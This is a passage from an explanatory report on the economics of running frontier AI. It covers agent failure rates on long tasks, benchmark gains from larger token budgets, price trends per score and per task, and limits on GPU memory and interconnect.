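If an agent's work could be checked perfectly and for free every hour, the cost would be proportional to the length of the task. The explosion in cost in Ord's model therefore comes from errors that the agent can't find or repair, rather than from length alone. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined 10,664 agent runs and found that success fell geometrically with task length, but at very different speeds. It fell fastest in a type of task where one wrong edit early on ruined every later step, and task structure mattered almost as much as model ability. Models have also become better at repairing errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that the later model was much more likely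 to change course after a mistake.

The bottom row of the table reflects a change of mind by Ord. In February 2026, after a reanalysis by another researcher, Ord gave up the constant error rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new curve has the form

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

with k around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. A value below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as the task proceeds, so that agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

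Zhao objects that success rates plotted against task length cannot show that an agent's error rate falls as it works. Suppose every task has its own constant error rate, high for some and low for others. The average success rate over all tasks then falls more slowly than it would with any single half-life, even though no agent's error rate fell during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, and in Zhao's main analyses they gave no evidence of a falling error rate for any model. For five leading models in one of METR's data sets, they suggested the opposite, under assumptions the data cannot confirm.

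The dispute matters for cost because retrying is more expensive when tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on one task and 10% on another, it needs an average of 1.1 attempts for the first and 10 for the second, or 5.6 per success across the two. Using its average success rate of 50% would give an estimate of only two. If such differences explain the curve, the bottom row of the table is too low.

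### What a bigger budget achieves

McFadyen and colleagues measured the return on extra tokens directly. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, namely Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench has 86 tasks at a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro consists of changes to real software, of which the study used 100.
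- FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and the study used 12.
- Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions from many fields. The study used 100 and left out multiple choice.
- HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a grader marks against physicians' criteria. The study used 100 from its hard section.

Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens (counting input, output and reasoning), and compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens. The models attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, they received a correct or incorrect result after each submission, or a score on HealthBench. Without it, they received only confirmation that their answer had been saved. They could submit up to 999 times, but a run ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer. The study also reused results from two cybersecurity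 tests, which covered ten models in all and allowed 50 million and 100 million tokens.

The table shows how much average scores rose between the budget that evaluators usually allow and the study's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, so that the benchmarks are comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
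|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little left to gain. But they raised TerminalBench's budget by barely a third, and over that range scores climbed almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath result is uncertain, since each of its 12 problems is worth 8 points and the gains varied widely between models.

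The study counts a score curve as flat if it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in the token budget over the last doubling. On HealthBench, scores flattened within 16,000 tokens for all six models. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores for five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models flattened early, while the later models mostly kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern. Scores were still rising at the limit for all six models on TerminalBench, and for all ten on a set of 71 hacking challenges with 50 million tokens each. In a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

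Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 9 when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks. Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

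The study also compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. The ten runs raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other benchmarks. This comparison, too, counts only the best of the ten answers, whereas a patient given ten pieces of medical advice would still have to work out which one to follow. Splitting the budget can also lower scores on tasks that need sustained work. Three of the newer models solved fewer FrontierMath problems in ten short runs than in one long one.

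### Two extreme cases

An early version of OpenAI's o3 became the standard example of an expensive answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The model solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both tests, so the difference in cost came entirely from the number of attempts. Using about 170 times as much computing raised the score by 12 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

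Nobody outside OpenAI knew what this had cost, because the model had no price yet. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle and later about $30,000, according to Dataconomy (2025). ARC Prize's current estimate is $4,560, based on the price of the later o3-pro. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

How hard a question is, and so how much it costs to answer, depends on the model. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the same score as o3, 88.0%, at $0.67 per puzzle, about 1/6,800 of o3's cost. By November 2026, several models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

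For any one model, though, extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on its lowest reasoning setting, 92.0% on the second-highest for $1.04, and 92.5% on the highest for $2.33. The last step more than doubled the cost for half a percentage point. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the lowest setting cost two and a half times as much per puzzle and solved only 62%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical when models think for longer.

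The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took far more computing. It had been open for about 90 years when an internal OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and that the proof arrived 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran throughout, each wrote around 40 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed, so the computing went into the number of agents.

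OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the tokens they wrote for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, excluding input tokens.

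In the same effort, nearly 100 agents needed about 50 hours for a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. That is roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

The 10,000 agents divided the work and shared ideas. They worked in groups whose members could communicate with each other, and OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem. After the Euler result, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Staff also used OpenAI's coding agent to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Without such a check, somebody would have had to find the one correct proof in the output of thousands of agents.

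### Steady returns and plateaus

Extra spending keeps improving results on tasks where a model can test its work, learn from the result and try something else, such as hacking challenges, command-line work and mathematics with a proof checker. It stops helping early where the model lacks the knowledge or cannot tell a better answer from a worse one, as on HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam falls in between, because the model can make many guesses but needs feedback on which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, though they tested only one simple agent design, and a better one might change where the gains level off.

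Even when returns are steady, each similar gain requires a tenfold increase in the budget. If the average gains in the study continued, ten more points on FrontierMath would take about 7 times the tokens, and ten more on Humanity's Last Exam almost 40 times. A shortage of compute therefore limits results most in mathematics, security and some kinds of programming, where a developer with a hundred times the budget can expect to solve problems that others cannot. It matters much less for a medical question on which the model's answer stops improving after the first few thousand tokens. In the study's runs without feedback, every HealthBench run and 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating its answer. In a third of the TerminalBench runs, the model was still trying new approaches when the tokens ran out.

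## Is the most capable AI getting cheaper or dearer to run?

Running the best AI model available has become several times more expensive every year, even though a given level of performance gets several times cheaper every year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a token falls tenfold but setting the next performance record takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

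### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends with the same data. They recovered token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, using the cheapest provider's price each time. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the price of running a whole benchmark once. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

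They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). The logit gives more weight to progress near the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as big a step as going from 50% to 55%. β₂, the number of interest, gives the yearly change in price for an unchanged score. For instance, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of 5.3 in a year.

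The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a well-informed buyer would ignore such a model. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year.

| Benchmark | Main estimate | 90% confidence interval | All models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

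This is the basis for the headline figure of 5 to 10 times a year. It is solid for science questions and mathematics, but for software the interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no fall.

Prices fell 31-fold a year for scores in the top band of GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for scores in the bottom band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and of mixture-of-experts designs. Prices for high scores probably also had further to fall because the first model to reach such a score often does so wastefully, as o3 did with its 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

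Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with public weights to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Any cloud company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. If hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, as the paper assumes, better algorithms account for a yearly fall of about 3-fold. Algorithms here include better training data and distillation. The 30% figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis whose title gives the gain as 30% more performance per dollar, a slightly smaller improvement that would leave about 3.5-fold for algorithms.

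The 3-fold figure describes the best offers on the market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced.

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated a much faster fall in prices, between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, Cottier's team tracked the price per token, but newer models write many more tokens per question. If the token price falls tenfold and the model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Second, the older analysis went back to April 2023, when the technology was new and prices may have dropped unusually fast. Third, it had just over a tenth as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI has since conceded that its early figures don't account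 for reasoning models and were probably unusually susceptible to distortion by models tuned to the benchmarks.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) avoids the token problem by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in 20 therefore costs 20 cents per correct answer. Where a human expert would be cheaper, or no model could solve the problem, the paper uses the expert's fee instead. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues restate this as a fall of about 25-fold a year on one set of problems and 3-fold on another, which is much closer to Gundlach's own range than to 1,000-fold.

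### The price of the best score

Gundlach and colleagues tracked only the best model at each date and found that the price of running a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The direction of these trends is easier to trust than their size, because they are based on only seven models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement in scores went along with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, about half did, since scores on the price frontier rose only about half as fast when they held the cost of the run constant. On the other two benchmarks, holding cost constant slowed progress by less than a fifth. In mathematics, a 10-cent budget bought about the same AIME score as a one-dollar budget had three months before. They suspect that reinforcement learning helped more in mathematics and programming, since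 it can improve a model without making each answer more expensive.

Across all models, the average cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. Cheaper tokens did not lower it because developers were offering larger models that reasoned for longer. Demand for chips would likewise stay flat or rise if customers keep moving to the newest model as soon as it appears.

### What an hour of AI work costs

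A benchmark price has no obvious yardstick, but a person's wage provides one. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), proposed dividing the cost of a task by the time a human would need for it. METR had published a chart of how the time horizon of several agents grows as they spend more on each task. If H(c) is the longest task, in human hours, that an agent completes half the time when it spends c dollars, then

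hourly cost = c ÷ H(c)

At first, each extra dollar adds more task length than the last, so the hourly cost falls. It is lowest where 1% more spending buys 1% more task length, which Ord calls the sweet spot. After that, the hourly cost rises steadily. Ord puts the saturation point where 1% more spending buys only 0.1% more task length, and admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Dollars per human hour |
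|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 (from xAI) | Sweet spot | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | 120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | 40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its limit | 350 |
| Human software engineer | Any length | 120 |

Taking GPT-5 from 45-minute to 2-hour tasks therefore raised the cost per task from about $10 to $240. At its limit, o3 cost about $525 for work that a person would do for $180, and it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, although Ord describes the correlation at the sweet spots as weak. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from spending that cannot keep growing, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the headline time horizons.

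Ord called this moderate evidence and listed its weaknesses. The chart covers few models. Some curves jump at the end because a model did not give its answer until its budget ran out. METR's prices for the OpenAI models, which have the most alarming numbers in the table, were still estimates based on the older o1, so these models may have been several times cheaper. Ord also never plotted hourly cost against release date, which is necessary to show that costs are rising.

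### Why Ord expects the bill to grow

The other half of the argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL is a very poor substitute for long reasoning, although better training could in principle make such reasoning unnecessary.

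The evidence comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing AIME scores as compute rises a hundredfold. Extra inference raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. To match 100 times more inference, a developer would need about 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more RL. OpenAI's training curve for o3 is consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

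At first, RL improved models for little extra compute, because developers were doing so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as the main phase of training, doing ten times more of it raises the total by less than a tenth. Once RL takes as much as the main phase, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI had reached this point and that its rivals were close to it. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time the model is used.

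Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000 figure. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, that the graphs have few data points, and that such slopes depend on details outsiders cannot see. The first objection is the weakest, since Ord found another version of the o1 graph with the relative scale marked. A better training method could also change the slope. In one smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, performance improved more than twice as fast with a newer RL method as with a standard one for the same increase in compute. Some tasks are out of reach for a model without RL however long it reasons, so for those tasks extra inference cannot substitute for RL.

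Ord's own comparisons also suggest that matching an older model's performance is getting cheaper, because newer models need fewer tokens. With about ten times the RL training, o3 needed a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same scores. GPT-5 needed a third as many as o3 on two benchmarks.

### Larger tasks or worse value

Epoch AI credits researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that launch costs matter mainly in relation to what people would charge for the same task. Costs can rise because agents are taking on larger tasks, which people would also charge more to do, or because agents are becoming more expensive relative to people doing the same work.

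Suppose an agent's time horizon grows from one hour to ten, and a person costs $120 an hour. If the agent's cost per task rises from $10 to $100, it stays at a twelfth of the human cost, and the same step could be repeated many times without changing that ratio. If the agent's cost rises from $10 to $1,000, it goes from a twelfth of the human cost to more than four fifths. Another such step would raise it to about eight times the human cost.

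This is a good answer to charts of total spending or tokens per task, but a weaker one to Ord, whose hourly cost already divides by the length of the task. It is still a reason to compare successive models rather than follow one model to its limit, and the few such comparisons that Ord's figures allow do not show hourly costs rising. Grok 4 came out a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and did 2-hour tasks at about a third of o3's hourly cost for 1.5-hour tasks. Four models are weak evidence, particularly since the prices for two of them are estimates.

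Greenblatt's distinction does not explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, because their benchmarks contained the same questions throughout. A person would have charged the same to answer them in 2025 as in 2024, so the best models did cost more to run relative to a human, though they may still have been far below the human price.

### How long a high price lasts

Epoch AI mainly replies that the burden is temporary. Every model in Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart cannot show how cheap the same ability becomes later. On FrontierMath, the set of expert-level problems, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same score in December with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 charges more per token, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight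 months. That is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the fivefold to tenfold that Epoch AI considers typical.

This comparison covers only one benchmark and one pair of models, but it agrees with the much larger sample of Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the outputs of large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable agent. The decline could therefore be slower or stop earlier for real work.

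How long customers have to wait follows from the two rates. If an ability first appears at k times the human price and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it reaches the human price after

ln(k) ÷ ln(f) years

By Ord's figures, o3 started at 2.9 times the human price. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, o3's would match the human price in eight months, and if it falls tenfold, in less than six. An ability that first appeared at 100 times the human price would take about three years at the slower rate and two at the faster.

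Ord is right that affordable use comes later than the record, and Epoch AI is right that the delay is limited for any particular ability. They disagree about whether k will keep growing from one generation to the next. Ord's chart is too small to show that it will, and Epoch AI's evidence does not address the question. The calculation also assumes that long agent tasks get cheaper as fast as exam questions do, and the nearest evidence for this, from SWE-bench Verified, is the thinnest in the debate.

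### List price and cost per task

Comparing costs over time or between models requires knowing what finished work costs, because list prices can be badly misleading. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on each of nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more over all nine sets. The share of reversals rose to 32% after Chen and colleagues added agent tasks and replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

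Most reversals come from hidden reasoning. On one competition problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer with explanations of nearly the same length, but GPT-5.2 had first written 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 11,749. Gemini's answer cost two and a half times as much. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs without reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. In the agent tasks, the number of steps also affects the cost, and one model may take ten times as many as another.

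The study's largest reversal, a factor of 28, is not quite a fair comparison, because the model that cost less to run, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have answered without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash cost up to 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason, on the same set of questions. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues tested each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. The models that cost more may therefore have given better answers.

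List prices for the best models have not fallen steadily. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $14 for GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025. OpenAI then listed GPT-6 Astra at $50, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. Anthropic also cut its price from $50 to $40 between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reports an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult benchmarks. The figures below are from June and July 2026.

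| Model | Cost per index task |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 |

The top two rows show that Fable 5, which set the record, cost over 80% more per task than Opus 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 scored 60 points on the index and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Chinese models with public weights are not always cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, up from $4 for the previous version, which brought its cost per task close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

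Record scores then became cheaper very quickly. Later that summer, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by a wide margin on a benchmark of long office tasks, at $17.79 per task compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. At the end of July, DeepSeek updated its small V4 Flash model, which scored 50 on the index for about 3 cents per task. Willison observed that models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

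The list prices of the autumn models are a poor guide to what a task costs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price and, at their highest settings, the same index score of 53, according to Artificial Analysis. At their lowest settings, a task cost $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.37 with Fable 5.1, although their scores at those settings may differ. GPT-6 Astra also took an average of 24 steps to finish office tasks, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1. In coding, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task cost $7.09 with GPT-6 Astra, only about 15% more than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though each token cost two and a half times as much. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, is slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis (2026) puts its cost per task about 17% lower.

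Very large differences in list price still tend to determine which model costs more to run. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, the amount of text agents read varied only sevenfold between models, and prices explained most of the range in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more than GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting and cost a fifth as much. The cheapest model read 2.6 times as much as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, for about 2% of the cost. The effort setting made less difference than price, but running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort instead of medium still typically made the same task 5.3 times as expensive, and the scores were no higher.

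## Can GPUs and TPUs keep improving fast enough?

AI chips are still improving fast, but demand for computing is growing faster, and one of the main sources of past gains is nearly used up. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100's.

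Performance per dollar also grew about 49% a year over the longer period from 2016 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 was in 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times as much computing power.

### Where the gains came from

Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors, so more fit on a chip and each uses less energy. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that speed at 16 bits per number rose 36% a year, and attributed this to more transistors, other manufacturing advances and designs specialised for AI. Part of the rise comes from using more silicon. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, which is close in size to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Blackwell chips have 208 billion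 on two such pieces, so each piece has only 30% more than the H100.

Physical limits still leave room for transistors to shrink. In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that ordinary silicon processors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. They added up the minimum energy a chip needs to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. At the recent pace reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), silicon would reach that limit around 2039, though progress could slow well before then.

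Shorter numbers have been an easier source of speed. Each halving of the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 went no lower than 8-bit. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number 4 and a 1-bit number 2. At most two halvings remain, which would make chips about four times faster. Accuracy may suffer before numbers reach 2 bits, since the methods that Patel and Singh survey use 3 or 4 bits per weight. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year excludes the gains from shorter numbers because it multiplies a chip's speed by the bits per number. Customers who moved from 16 bits to 4 therefore gained more than 49% a year, but they cannot repeat that move.

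Designers have also enlarged the package, which holds the processor and its memory on a common base. Nvidia's has grown from one piece of processor silicon to two and from four stacks of memory to eight. Its rated power doubled from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,400 for the GB300. A larger package makes each chip faster and saves some communication, but it also uses more silicon, memory and electricity, so the cost per operation falls much less than speed rises. Further growth depends on cooling and on how many memory stacks fit around the processor's edge.

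The most recent large gain came from linking more chips into one machine. Nvidia's fastest links joined 8 chips in the H100 generation and now join 72 GB300s. Peak arithmetic speed does not capture the benefit, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also counts memory and communication. The index estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300 scores 8 times as high as an H200, far more than its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic. Vera Rubin, the GB300's successor, scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300.

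The index estimates what the hardware could do with ideal software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Nvidia reports a bigger jump from the H200, up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt, but that is the company's own best result, for one model and one speed target. A 2.2-fold gain in one generation is still large. The 8-fold gain was exceptional because bigger machines, more memory and 4-bit arithmetic arrived at almost the same time.

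### Memory falls behind arithmetic

Decode rereads the weights and the KV cache for every token, so faster arithmetic speeds it up little unless memory bandwidth also rises. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, or 55% a year, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or 33% a year. AI doesn't use 64-bit numbers, but the gap appears at 16 bits too. According to the specifications in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), Nvidia's V100 can perform 139 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, the A100 about 200 and the H100 about 295. To keep the arithmetic circuits busy, software has to perform about twice as many operations per byte on an H100 as on a V100.

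Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The table gives the highest values Ma and Patterson list for each generation, along with the accelerators that use it.

| Memory | Introduced | GB/s per stack | GB per stack | Accelerators (number of stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 (5) |
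| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | Blackwell, including GB300 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Vera Rubin (8), OpenAI's Jalapeño (6) |

Most leading chips in use in 2026 still used HBM3E memory, including the B300 and GB300. By Li's index, those two alone provided 47% of the world's capacity for running agents by the middle of the year. HBM4 was just arriving. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin in November, and OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño, its first custom chip, before the end of the year.

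HBM4 narrows the gap somewhat. Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory at a rated power of 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. The H100 has the same rated power and reads 3.35 terabytes a second. The 4.6-fold gain took about four years, which works out to 46% a year, well above the 33% a year of the decade to 2022. Each of Jalapeño's memory stacks delivers about 2,570 gigabytes a second, more than the figure in the table.

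The gain will be hard to repeat in the same way. HBM4 doubles the connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048 without running each one faster (TrendForce, 2026). They all have to cross the edge of the processor, which has room for a limited number. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* calls this edge the basic limit on HBM and adds that the circuits driving the connections can use hundreds of watts.

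Cost is the more worrying trend. Ma and Patterson find that the cost of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make and package. The cost of ordinary DDR4 memory fell between 2022 and 2025, by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. Memory chips are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years.

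HBM has therefore become the largest part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processor silicon's share stayed at 13% to 14%, so even if that silicon were free, an accelerator's components would be only about an eighth cheaper.

### Delay between chips

Chips that share a model exchange only small messages during decode, so delay matters more than the amount of data a link can carry.

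Erdil's simplest model shows why adding chips eventually makes a token slower. Suppose N chips divide each table of weights in both directions, like the squares of a chessboard, with √N chips in each row and column. To combine results, data makes about 2 × (√N − 1) hops from chip to chip, and each hop takes about a microsecond. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, with its 320 exchanges per token and 20.9 milliseconds of weight reading on one H100, the time per token in milliseconds is

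0.64 × (√N − 1) + 20.9 ÷ N

This gives 5.9 milliseconds per token with 4 chips, 3.2 with 16, and 4.8 with 64. Real delays are longer, and a tree-shaped network would make the increase from 16 to 64 chips smaller, but there is always some number of chips that minimizes the time per token. At that number, and when many chips share the model, halving the delay per hop cuts the time per token by about 37%, nearly twice the gain from doubling memory bandwidth.

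Giving each request a larger share of a Vera Rubin machine speeds it up much less than proportionally. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that when a machine handled 1,536 requests at once, each received 31.9 tokens a second. When the same type of machine handled only five, each received 160.9, so about 300 times as much hardware per request made each one five times as fast. The test does not separate the delay between chips from other causes, such as reading the model's weights.

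The delay could be shorter. Light takes a microsecond to travel about 200 metres of optical fibre, so nearly all of the delay within a rack comes from electronics and software. Ma and Patterson suggest network layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory. Some of these layouts carry less data in total, which would make them a poor choice for training.

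### The limit on training

Training can use far more chips at once than inference because it processes millions of tokens together. But some of its steps have to happen one after another, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this constraint to calculate the largest training run that fits into three months.

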